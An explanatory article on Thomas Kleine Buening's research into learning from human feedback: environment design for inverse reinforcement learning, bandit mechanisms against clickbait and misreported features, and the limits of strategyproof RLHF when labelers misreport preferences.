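# Thomas Kleine Buening's work on strategic human feedback and mechanism design for RLHF

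## Career, basic terms and learning from honest demonstrations

Thomas Kleine Buening is a machine learning researcher who studies how computer systems can learn what people want. Such a system may watch someone carry out a task, record which links they click, or ask them which of two answers they prefer. Most methods take this evidence more or less at face value. Much of Kleine Buening's work examines cases where that is a mistake because the people who supply the data have a stake in what the system learns, such as a seller who wants clicks or a rater who wants a chatbot to favor their views. The earliest papers assume an honest human teacher.

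Kleine Buening took a doctorate at the University of Oslo, then moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and began a postdoctoral fellowship at the ETH AI Center in Zurich in 2025. (A paper from the Oslo years spells the surname Büning.) On the staff page *Thomas Kleine Buening*, Kleine Buening names Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Giorgia Ramponi of the University of Zurich as mentors and describes a current interest in applying reward learning, game theory and mechanism design to the fine-tuning of large language models.

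Every entry on Kleine Buening's own list, *Publications and Preprints*, has co-authors. Christos Dimitrakakis, a computer scientist at the University of Neuchâtel, appears on seven of them between 2022 and 2025. The topics move from learning goals by watching people to recommendation systems that content providers try to game (two papers in 2024), labelers who misreport their preferences (one in 2025), and learning from chatbot users (one in 2026).

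### The basic terms

A *reward function* is a rule that scores how good an action or output is for someone. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it might give one point for each clean patch of floor and subtract fifty for a broken vase. A *policy* is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions or outputs, such as "turn left at a wall, and return to the dock when the battery runs low". Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

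Nobody can write down a reward function for a good answer to a medical question. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead trains a model on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. A *labeler*, the person who makes those judgments, might read two replies to "Why is the sky blue?" and mark the second as better. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function that scores preferred replies higher, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot's policy toward high-scoring replies.

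In a *bandit problem*, the learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") of unknown value and learns only from the options it chose. For example, a news site may have one free slot on its front page and three articles to fill it. It learns how often readers click on the article it shows, but nothing about the other two. *Regret* is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option. If 10% of readers click on the best article and 6% on another, a site that shows the weaker one to 1,000 readers before switching to the best has an expected regret of 40 clicks.

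The remaining terms come from game theory and can be explained with an office thermostat. Three colleagues would like 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each wants the setting as close as possible to their own figure. The building manager asks each of them for a number between 15 and 30 and sets the thermostat to the average. Honest answers give 21. But the colleague who wants 25 can raise the setting to nearly 23 by answering 30, and the other two have a similar incentive to answer too low. If they report 15, 15 and 30, the thermostat is set to 20. The second colleague then has exactly the right temperature, and the other two have already exaggerated as far as the rules allow. These three dishonest reports form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone.

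*Mechanism design* means choosing the rules of a procedure so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Here the manager could use the middle report instead of the average. If everyone answers honestly, the result is 20, and the colleague who wants 25 gains nothing by answering 30 because the middle report is still 20. This rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

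### One path, many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behavior a reward function that would explain it. The method is attractive where people can show what they want more easily than they can describe it. But many reward functions typically fit the same behavior. The Oxford doctoral thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* puts this first among the reasons the problem is hard.

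More data of the same kind does not help identify a person's goal. A commuter who takes the same road every morning may love the view or may just want to get to work, and watching a hundred more mornings will not show which. Seeing which route the commuter takes when that road is closed would. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposes roughly this approach. The learner changes the environment between demonstrations, choosing changes for which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. Victor Villin, also at Neuchâtel, shares first authorship with Kleine Buening. The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, and was among the 1.5% of submissions given an oral presentation.

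A corridor with six squares shows the idea at its smallest. The expert starts at S.

`A . S . . B`

Suppose a walk ends at A or B, and a reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every step it takes to get there (the same discount as in the paper's mazes). The learner knows that A is a goal worth 1, but gives equal odds to two reward functions: in one, B is also a goal worth 1, and in the other, B is lava worth −1. In an open corridor, the expert walks left to A under both, because A is worth 0.81 from the start and B at most 0.73. Even a thousand flawless demonstrations would therefore leave the odds at fifty-fifty. If an obstacle blocks the way from the start to A, the expert walks right if B is a goal and stays put if B is lava, so the learner can identify the reward function from one demonstration.

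A person can see at a glance where the obstacle should go, but an algorithm needs a criterion. Kleine Buening and colleagues build theirs from the loss of a policy π in an environment T under a reward function R, meaning the best value anyone could achieve there minus the value that π achieves. The learner does not know R, so it averages this loss over its current belief P about reward functions, which gives the *Bayesian regret* of the policy. For each environment it finds the policy with the smallest Bayesian regret, and it then picks the environment in which even that policy does worst:

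$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P}\left[V^{*}_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right]$$

In the open corridor, the policy "go left" is optimal under both reward functions, so the score is 0. With A closed off, "go right" loses 0.73 if B is lava, and "stay" loses 0.73 if B is a goal. Each policy loses nothing in the other case, so the average loss is about 0.36 for both. With both sides closed off, no policy can reach A or B, so all policies are equally good and the score is 0 again. The learner therefore closes off A and leaves B open.

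The third case matters in practice because a learner that only looked for environments where its policy got little reward would keep building unsolvable mazes and learn nothing from them. Choosing environments by regret avoids this, because regret compares the policy's reward with the best achievable reward.

The criterion also differs from one that only seeks to reduce uncertainty. If the doubt about B were instead between "goal" and "bare floor", then with A closed off, walking right would lose no reward under either reward function. The regret would be 0, and the learner would have no reason to ask for that demonstration even though it would be informative. That seems right to me, or at least defensible, when an expert's time is expensive, because this doubt can never make the learner lose reward.

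That is defensible when every demonstration costs an expert's time, since the doubt can never cost anything.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the learner can stop once the score reaches zero, because the average of the remaining candidate reward functions then yields an optimal policy in every environment the learner could have chosen. Value is linear in reward, so the policy with the least Bayesian regret is optimal for the average reward function. If that policy's average loss is zero, its loss must be zero under each candidate. The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, and it covers only the environments available to the learner.

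*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) is the forerunner of this work. In it, a learner can unlock doors in a maze but does not know the target. The learner commits to a policy before its human partner moves, and so in effect chooses the maze the human walks through. The three researchers show that the learner can work out the shared reward function efficiently when its policies have a large effect on what the human's actions lead to.

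### Two algorithms

The first algorithm, ED-BIRL, combines environment design with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and suits small problems with finitely many states. It needs a model of the expert's behavior and uses a common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q\*(s,a)). Here Q\* is the best total reward obtainable after that action. The expert acts at random when c = 0 and approaches optimal behavior as c grows.

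After each demonstration, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all observed actions across all mazes so far and weights the result by its prior belief. The values Q\* differ from maze to maze, but the reward function behind them must be the same in every maze, which narrows down the candidates. The algorithm then draws a sample of reward functions from the updated belief, finds the maze with the highest score, and requests the next demonstration there.

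For larger problems, such as simulated robots, this is too slow. ED-AIRL builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the expert alongside a classifier to distinguish the two, and extracts a reward function from the classifier. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend AIRL to several environments by training one policy and one classifier for each, with a single shared reward function. There is no proper belief to average over, so they construct a makeshift one from separate reward estimates, each based on a single environment. They then choose the next environment as the one where the shared estimate does worst when judged by the separate ones. Computation grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds on a simulated robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

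### What the experiments found

The main maze has three goal squares worth 1 and strips of lava worth −1. The learner can move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it sees two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the goal in the top right corner, because it was the nearest and the expert always went there. Random mazes did little better, and some walled the expert in. These maze results are single illustrations, so a test on randomly generated problems with 50 states is better evidence. Averaged over five such problems, each with 500 test environments, ED-BIRL lost less reward than either alternative in every round.

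The harder experiments use a continuous maze and four simulated robots. For each task, the researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by adding walls to the maze or altering gravity and the robots' bodies. They gave every method 50 demonstrations. They compared ED-AIRL with a version that uses randomly chosen environments (DR-AIRL), with ordinary AIRL in a single environment, and with three methods that copy the expert's behavior without estimating a reward function: behavioral cloning, GAIL and RIME. The scores below are averages over the test environments, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

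| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL (chosen environments) | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| DR-AIRL (random environments) | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| AIRL (one environment) | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −10 | −4 | −45 |
| GAIL | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| Behavioral cloning | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

(These are the figures from the paper's appendix. The main text has −6 for behavioral cloning on Hopper, probably a copying slip, because the same pair of numbers appears there for GAIL on HalfCheetah.)

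ED-AIRL scores higher than single-environment AIRL on every task, though both fail on Ant. How much of the gain comes from choosing the environments deliberately, rather than just using several, depends on the task. In the maze, random variety added almost nothing to the test score (53 against 52), while deliberate choice added 18 points. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, variety brought gains of more than 20 points, and the random version finished slightly ahead of ED-AIRL, by margins no larger than the standard errors. The evidence for choosing environments deliberately therefore comes mainly from the maze and Swimmer.

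Plain copying is the other awkward comparison for ED-AIRL. Behavioral cloning and GAIL outperformed the expert on Swimmer and were the only methods to make any progress on Ant. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that AIRL was already known to fail on the standard version of Ant, and that they kept that version to see whether more environments would help, which they did not. ED-AIRL has the best average test score over the four tasks in the paper's main text, about 57, but its average drops to 28 with Ant included, behind behavioral cloning at 47. One very bad result weighs heavily in an average like that, but the method clearly depends on a working reward-learning step, which the researchers themselves call unstable.

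Where the step works, the learned reward functions show why a single environment is not enough. In the continuous maze, the expert collected three targets in the order right, middle, left, and ordinary AIRL learned to reward that order. When the right-hand target was out of reach, its reward function penalized the agent for collecting the other two. More demonstrations in the same maze did not significantly improve AIRL, whereas ED-AIRL improved until it leveled off at about 65% of expert performance after 25 demonstrations. ED-AIRL also learned to avoid a decoy environment in which the agent cannot move.

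### The workshops on models of human feedback

All of this assumes an expert who errs at random, if at all, and who tries to do well in each maze without considering what the learner will conclude. Kleine Buening and six other researchers held a workshop on whether such assumptions are sound on July 26, 2024, at the same conference in Vienna. In *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues write that most current methods rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about what people's feedback means. The longer statement on the ICML (2024) workshop site gives as examples the assumptions that people act rationally, give unbiased feedback and all have similar opinions. It adds that researchers keep reusing simple models of feedback without checking whether they fit. The maze paper's model of the expert is arguably an example of this.

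Kleine Buening signed the statement with Harshit Sikchi, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Aadirupa Saha and Lirong Xia. It calls for work on a problem but does not measure how often the assumptions fail or how much damage results. Searches under Kleine Buening's name found no individual talk, interview or post on AI safety, and a statement by seven people is not enough to attribute views on AI risk to any one of them.

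The speakers were Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University and David Lindner of Google DeepMind. The organizers also wanted people from outside machine learning, so their call for papers (Sikchi 2024, *CfP*) invited work on behavioral economics, cognitive science and computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

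The second workshop took place in Vancouver on July 18, 2025. The previous year's complaint appeared again on the ICML (2025) workshop site. Kleine Buening was again an organizer, this time with Belen Martin Urcelay, Micah Carroll, Maria Teresa Parreira, Andreas Krause and Anca Dragan. Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues' *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* lists invited talks by Matthew Luebbers, Gillian Hadfield, Valentina Pyatkin and Natasha Jaques. Julian Manyika, Michael Wooldridge and Jiarui Gan had a poster on mechanism design for alignment. Gan also co-wrote Kleine Buening's 2025 paper on labelers who misreport.

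## Recommendation algorithms when the recommended items behave strategically

Unlike the experts in the maze experiments, a landlord who writes the title and picks the photos for an Airbnb listing has a reason to mislead the learner, because an attractive listing gets clicks whether or not the flat is good. Kleine Buening wrote two papers about such cases with Aadirupa Saha of Apple, Christos Dimitrakakis, and Haifeng Xu of the University of Chicago. Both treat recommendation as a bandit problem in which every arm belongs to someone who knows the algorithm and wants the arm to do well. The platform cannot pay or fine these sellers, so it can influence them only through what it recommends.

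### A model of clickbait

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) studies a model called the strategic click-bandit. The platform first announces its algorithm. Each of K sellers, the arms of the bandit, then chooses a click rate s for its item, which is the probability that a user who sees the item clicks on it. A real seller would do this through the headline or thumbnail. The seller cannot change μ, the item's average value to a user who has clicked. The platform initially knows neither s nor μ. In each of T rounds, it shows one item, sees whether the user clicks, and gets a noisy reading of the item's value only if the user does. Each seller wants as many clicks as possible.

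The platform likes clicks too, but not if the item disappoints. The paper's running example of its utility is

$$u(s,\mu)=s\mu-\lambda(s-\mu)^2$$

The first term is the expected value from showing the item once, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for a mismatch between click rate and value. With λ = 5, the platform's preferred click rate is 1.1μ, so a little exaggeration benefits the platform. The theorems cover a much wider class of utilities.

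Suppose the best item has μ = 0.8. Each showing is worth 0.672 to the platform at the preferred click rate of 0.88, but only 0.6 at a click rate of 1, which gives the seller 14% more clicks. If the platform knows every μ exactly and always shows the best item, the seller appears in every round regardless of the headline, and so chooses a click rate of 1.

Ranking the items by utility instead does not solve this. If the runner-up has μ = 0.7, the most it can offer the platform is about 0.51, and the best item wins with 0.6 even as clickbait. Competition helps only when the rival is close: a runner-up with μ = 0.79 could offer 0.655, and the best item's seller would have to stop at a click rate of about 0.94. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both of these all-knowing algorithms lose a constant amount per round in every Nash equilibrium, so their regret grows in proportion to T. (They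 put the loss from clickbait in the example with 0.8 and 0.7 at 0.1 or more per round. Their own formula gives 0.072, which leaves the argument intact.)

### How UCB-S removes an arm

Their alternative, UCB-S, adds a screening test to a standard bandit method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which ranks arms by optimistic estimates so that it does not neglect the ones it knows little about. It works as follows:

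1. Among the arms still in play, choose the one with the highest optimistic estimate of μ. This is the average value observed so far plus √(2 log T / m), where m is the number of clicks.
2. Show the item, and record the click and the value if there is one.
3. Compute a range for the arm's click rate (the observed average plus or minus √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of showings) and a similar range for μ, using m.
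4. Find the preferred click rate for every μ in its range. If the whole click-rate range lies above all of these, or below all of them, remove the arm permanently.
5. If no arms are left, choose at random among all of them for the remaining rounds.

If the item with μ = 0.8 has a click rate of 1 and T = 50,000, each range extends about 0.15 either way after 1,000 showings. The true click rate might be as low as 0.85 and the preferred rate as high as 1, so the algorithm keeps the item. After roughly 6,600 showings, the ranges extend only 0.057 either way and no longer overlap. The algorithm then removes the item, leaving the seller with about 6,600 clicks. An honest seller with the same item could have collected up to 44,000.

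However, a small exaggeration goes unpunished. If the observed averages match the true ones, an item with a click rate of 0.92 would avoid elimination for all 50,000 rounds, and the platform would lose less than 0.01 each time it showed the item.

Under step 5, it is not stable for every seller to cheat. The platform would have no honest seller to recommend instead, but any one seller could then get all the recommendations by staying honest.

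Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that UCB-S always has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly with sellers who randomize, and they bound how far click rates can differ from the preferred ones in every equilibrium. For the best arm, the difference is at most of order √(K log T / T). A weaker arm can deviate further, in proportion to its shortfall in μ, because the platform shows it less often and so estimates it less precisely. Checking every seller closely would require showing users items they do not much like.

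The regret is at most of the order of √(KT log T) in every equilibrium, so the loss per round goes to zero as T grows. No algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(KT), which is also the limit for an ordinary bandit problem with honest arms. In this model, then, regret grows at almost the same rate with strategic sellers as with honest ones.

The simulations used four arms with values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, and λ = 5. Each arm's seller started out of equilibrium, at a click rate of 1, and after each of 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds adjusted the rate slightly in the direction that would bring more clicks. Averaged over 10 runs, the best arm settled close to its preferred rate of 0.825, and the weaker arms stayed further from theirs, as the theory predicts.

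Under ordinary UCB, all four sellers' click rates stayed close to 1. According to the utility formula, the platform then loses at least about 0.15 in utility per round, even when it shows the best item. UCB-S had higher regret at first because it eliminated every seller and then chose at random, but it did much better than UCB once the sellers had adapted. The results were similar when click rates started at 0 or 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues presented this work at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

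### When sellers misreport features

A click rate is a single number that the seller sets once, but on many platforms sellers also supply facts about the item, and which facts matter depends on the user. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies this setting. In each round a user arrives, and each arm has a true list of d features describing how well it suits that user. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ\* common to all arms. Each seller sees the true features x\* but may report a different list x, and wants the platform to choose the arm as often as possible. The reward still depends on the true features, so falsely listing a hotel as quiet does not increase the reward from recommending it.

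If a platform trusts the reports, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, even if it knows θ\*. When it picks the arm with the highest promised reward, any seller who promises less than the highest figure is not chosen. So in the only equilibrium every seller reports the best possible features, all arms look identical, and the platform chooses at random. With two hotels worth 0.8 and 0.4 to each visitor, random choice loses 0.2 on average in every round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

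The same argument applies to LinUCB, the standard algorithm for learning θ\* while making recommendations. It also applies to a method designed to withstand corrupted features, because that method's guarantee is useful only when the total corruption is small, and nothing limits the corruption here.

### The grim trigger

The platform cannot see the true features, but it can compare what an arm promised with what it delivered. One bad stay proves little, since rewards are noisy, so the test uses running totals. Kleine Buening and colleagues begin with the case where θ\* is known. Their Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism (GGTM) picks the highest promise among the active arms and permanently removes an arm once

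$$\sum \langle\theta^*,x\rangle \;>\; \sum r + 2\sqrt{n\log T}$$

Both sums run over the n rounds in which the platform chose that arm. The left side is the total promised reward, r is the observed reward in each round, and the last term allows for bad luck. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where a player using a grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

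The allowance grows with the square root of n, while a constant exaggeration adds up in proportion to n, so the test always catches it given enough rounds. With T = 10,000 and average luck, an arm that promises 0.1 too much each time is removed after about 3,700 selections, and one that promises 0.3 too much after about 410. An arm that exaggerates by 0.06 would barely last the whole run. The probability that the test removes an honest arm is at most 1/T².

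The problem looks much harder when θ\* is unknown, because the platform has to estimate the weights from reports that may be false, and an arm can make almost any weights look plausible. The paper's central observation is that the platform only needs accurate predictions for each arm, not the true weights. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) therefore fits separate weights for each arm from that arm's own reports and rewards. It selects arms using optimistic predictions and removes an arm when the sum of its pessimistic predictions exceeds its total observed reward plus the same allowance as before.

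This can work because the weights adjust to a consistent lie. If a hotel doubles every feature in every round, OptGTM will learn weights half as large for that hotel and predict its rewards correctly. Even a lie this large has no lasting effect on which hotel the platform recommends. A change in the lie triggers removal if it makes past predictions too high. The test therefore uses the predictions as they stood in each round. The latest weights would not reveal the error, because the fitting procedure chooses them to match the rewards already observed. Separate weights also stop a group of sellers from jointly distorting the estimates for everyone else.

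### What strategic arms cost

With honest arms, the best achievable regret in this kind of problem grows like d√T, leaving out logarithmic factors. OptGTM's bound for honest arms is d√(KT), with the extra √K arising because it learns about each arm separately. Its bound for every Nash equilibrium is dK²√(KT). With five arms, that is 25 times its bound for honest arms and about 56 times d√T.

These are upper limits with unspecified constants, so the ratios are not forecasts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the K² is an artifact of their proof and that the true rate is d√(KT). The K² arises from rounds in which the mechanism has already removed the current user's best arm. Different users have different best arms, so removing a hotel hurts the platform as well as the hotel.

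Honesty is only an approximate equilibrium. If all the other sellers are honest, a seller can gain at most about d√(KT) selections by lying, a share of T that approaches zero as T grows. This is weaker than approximate strategyproofness, which would require the limit on gains from lying to hold whatever the other sellers did.

In the special case where θ\* is known and rewards have no noise, a strategyproof mechanism can ensure exact honesty. The platform removes an arm at the first discrepancy and reserves the last K + 1 rounds for a random draw among the survivors. A lie can win one extra selection before discovery, but each survivor expects at least (K + 1)/K selections in the draw, so an arm never gains by lying. With noise, a single lie cannot be detected statistically, and the researchers conjecture that no algorithm can then both make honesty an exact equilibrium and keep regret low.

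All these guarantees for noisy rewards also assume that a seller never reports a value below the true one. The paper's appendix gives a counterexample for when this assumption fails. One seller's item is worth 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, and its rival's is always worth 1/4. If the first seller always reports 1/2, its underreporting in good rounds offsets its overreporting in bad ones, so its average reward matches its average report. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the platform cannot distinguish it from an honest seller whose item is always worth 1/2. The platform therefore picks the first seller every round, although it should do so in only half of them, and keeps losing 1/8 per round on average. Checking the variance of the rewards might catch this if the platform knew how noisy they should be, but the researchers leave that open.

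The simulations had five arms, five features and 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, and sellers again adjusted gradually between epochs. The researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. In the first epoch, when sellers were honest, LinUCB did better than OptGTM. By the last epoch, LinUCB did little better than choosing at random, while OptGTM's performance had hardly changed. Sellers still misreported their features under OptGTM, but gained little by it. Kleine Buening and colleagues published the paper in 2024 at NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences.

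### COBRA: checking an arm against the others

Judging an arm only by its own record leaves nothing outside the record to compare it with. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *COBRA* and propose a different test. (This Saha is Indrajit Saha of Kyushu University, not Kleine Buening's co-author.) COBRA predicts what an arm should earn from its reported features, using weights estimated from all the *other* arms. If even a pessimistic version of that prediction exceeds an optimistic estimate of what the arm has earned, COBRA removes the arm. The hotel that doubled all its features would fail this test if the other hotels were honest. Catching such exaggeration matters if users read the listings, because OptGTM protects only the choice of hotel, not the accuracy of the descriptions.

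COBRA also selects arms using one pooled estimate, which removes the extra √K when the arms are honest. The table compares the growth rates of regret, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Honest arms | Arms in any Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | d√T | T |
| OptGTM | d√(KT) | dK²√(KT) |
| COBRA | d√T | d√T + √(KT) |

The big apparent improvement in the bottom right entry rests on stronger assumptions. Verma and colleagues rule out collusion and, like their predecessors, under-reporting. They also assume that the pooled optimistic estimate stays at or above the value that the reported features would truly have, even though the estimate may rest on false reports. If four out of five hotels double their features, the pooled weights come out far too low, so this assumption fails and the one honest hotel looks worse than it is. Verma and colleagues acknowledge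 that when several arms misreport, all the estimates become biased and no guarantee is possible without additional conditions. They also say that the two sets of assumptions are not directly comparable.

In the paper's experiments, which used five agents, ten features, 1,000 users and 20 repetitions, COBRA had lower regret than LinUCB and OptGTM, including when all agents were honest. But the dishonest agents exaggerated by a random 10% to 20% and did not adapt to the algorithm. The experiments therefore test how well COBRA tolerates exaggeration, but provide little evidence about whether COBRA discourages it. The paper extends the method to non-linear reward functions, which OptGTM does not cover. Verma lists it as an ICLR 2026 workshop paper.

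### When exclusion works as an incentive

Exclusion only deters a seller who expects to come back. In *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025), each agent cares only about a single round, as a patient in a clinical trial might, so the threat of exclusion from later rounds has no effect. The algorithm has to make honesty the best choice within that round, and Hu and Duan prove that theirs does so in a Bayesian version of the problem. Exclusion would also do little to deter a seller who can reopen under a new name, a possibility that neither of Kleine Buening's models includes.

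Sellers must also believe the threat of removal. Both papers assume that the platform publicly commits to its algorithm before the sellers act. But once GGTM or OptGTM has removed a popular hotel, the platform would often earn more by letting it back in, and if every seller fails the test, the platform must stop recommending and earn nothing. Sellers who expect to be let back in have less reason to be honest. Software can carry out the commitment automatically, but a company can change its software, so the assumption is more plausible for small sellers than for one that brings in a large share of the revenue.

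The assumption that sellers play a Nash equilibrium seems less worrying, because sellers in both sets of simulations only gradually adjusted their behavior to get more clicks or selections, and the mechanisms still worked. However, those sellers changed their behavior only between epochs. The clickbait paper leaves open whether UCB-S would still work if sellers changed their headlines during a run.

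Every version of the test also needs a reward that the seller cannot fake. If a hotel could buy good reviews and the platform counted reviews as reward, the measured reward would match what the hotel promised, and the test would not detect the deception. The problem is harder with labelers who misreport which of two chatbot answers they prefer, because there is no later reward to check their stated preferences against.

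## What labelers gain by misreporting, and the limits of strategyproof RLHF

No later reward reveals whether a labeler lied, so any protection has to come from how developers combine the labelers' answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Jiarui Gan, Debmalya Mandal and Marta Kwiatkowska ask how much protection is possible and what developers must give up to get it. They posted the paper in March 2025 and revised it in October for NeurIPS. The published abstract states the main results, but the examples and proofs that follow come from the March version.

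### Lying by adopting a false reward function

In the model, k labelers each compare n pairs of outputs. The pairs are fixed in advance, so a labeler controls only which output in each pair they report preferring. Each output a to a prompt s has a list of features φ(s,a), for example its accuracy, politeness and length. Labeler i's reward is a weighted sum of these features, ⟨θᵢ\*, φ(s,a)⟩, and only the labeler knows the weights θᵢ\*.

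Even honest labelers are not perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeler with weights θ prefers a to b with probability

$$P_\theta(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)-\phi(s,b)\rangle\right)}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the labeler picks each output half the time. The probability of picking a rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The data therefore show which output a labeler prefers and how strongly.

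A dishonest labeler chooses false weights and answers every question as a person with those weights would. This excludes some lies, such as consistently preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, because no set of weights produces that pattern.

Let Jᵢ(π) be labeler i's true average reward under policy π. Write Dᵢ\* for the labels that i would give honestly, D̃ᵢ for labels from false weights, and D₋ᵢ for everyone else's labels. An RLHF algorithm, which turns all these labels into a policy π̂, is strategyproof if

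$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i})\big)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i})\big)\right]$$

for every labeler, every set of false weights and everything the others might report. The expectation averages over the chance element in labeler i's own answers.

### Exaggerating a real preference

An example with two labelers and two options shows that ordinary methods fail this test. Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0) and cares only about the first feature, while labeler 2 has weights (0, 1) and cares only about the second. Option a has features (1/2, 1/2), and option b has features (3/4, 0).

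| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1's reward according to the false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average the algorithm sees after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest labels, an algorithm that maximizes the average reward chooses a. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the algorithm chooses b. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5.

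The lie would be hard to spot, because labeler 1 does prefer b. An honest labeler 1 would choose b over a in about 56% of comparisons. The false weights raise this to 68%, and any rate above 62% changes the outcome.

MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler, fails in a similar way. Suppose labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Option a then gives both labelers 0.5, option b gives them 0.75 and 0.375, and the method chooses a. After the same lie, labeler 1 seems to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b. Labeler 1 again gains 0.25, this time at a cost of 0.125 to labeler 2. (The average reward actually rises here. The loser is the worst-off labeler, whom the method is meant to protect.)

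### Inventing a preference

A labeler can do far more damage by claiming to value something that nobody values. Suppose four labelers want accurate answers, and a fifth wants answers that mention a football club. None of them cares whether the answers rhyme. Answer a is accurate and leaves out the club. Answer b is an inaccurate rhyming poem that mentions the club in passing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues cap the overall size of a labeler's weights. Suppose the cap is 1, the four labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1/4, and the fifth gives the club a weight of 1. The features (accuracy, club, rhyme) are roughly (1, 0, 0) for a and (0, 0.01, 1) for b. The true average reward is then 0.2 for a and 0.002 for b.

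If the fifth labeler claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, the two answers look almost equally good, but the exact feature values give b a slight lead, so the algorithm chooses the poem. Social welfare falls by 99%, and the fifth labeler gains 0.01. An even fainter mention of the club would bring the welfare loss closer to 100%.

These figures are averages over the labelers, following the March version's definition of social welfare. That version's proof of this result sums the rewards instead, which makes the absolute loss k times larger but does not change the percentage.

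The example works because the other four labelers' preferences are weak and add up to only one labeler's at full strength. If each of the four gave accuracy a weight of 1, the accurate answer would average 0.8, and a single labeler who lied could raise the poem's apparent average only to 0.2.

### The 1/k limit

A different algorithm might remove the incentive to lie and still find a good policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general: in the worst case, a strategyproof algorithm achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. With five labelers, and an algorithm that makes no random choices, it runs as follows:

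1. Take a single prompt and let each candidate in the election be a possible answer. Give every answer a feature of its own, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking. Each labeler's reward is 1 for their favorite answer, just under 1 for their second choice, and close to 0 for the others.
2. If no labeler can gain by lying to the algorithm, it is also a voting rule that no voter can gain by lying to. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, leaves only two kinds of such rule. Either at most two candidates can ever win, or one fixed voter is a dictator whose favorite among the possible winners always wins.
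3. If only two answers can ever win, suppose all five labelers put two other answers at the top. The algorithm's average reward is then close to 0, although 1 was available.
4. If there is a dictator, suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favorite last and the dictator's second choice first. The algorithm picks the dictator's favorite, which has an average reward of 1/5. The second choice would have given almost 1.

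Algorithms can also use chance, for instance by drawing the dictator at random. Suppose the five labelers have different favorites but the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to each. A random dictator never picks this compromise, so the average reward is again 1/5.

The March proof uses an example of this kind and a version of the theorem for lotteries, in which every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictators and rules restricted to a fixed pair of candidates. That version is too narrow, because Gibbard's theorem for lotteries also allows other rules that depend on only one voter's report. One such rule draws a labeler at random and flips a coin between that labeler's top two answers. No labeler can gain by misreporting, yet the rule picks the compromise half the time and achieves about 60% of the best welfare in the example.

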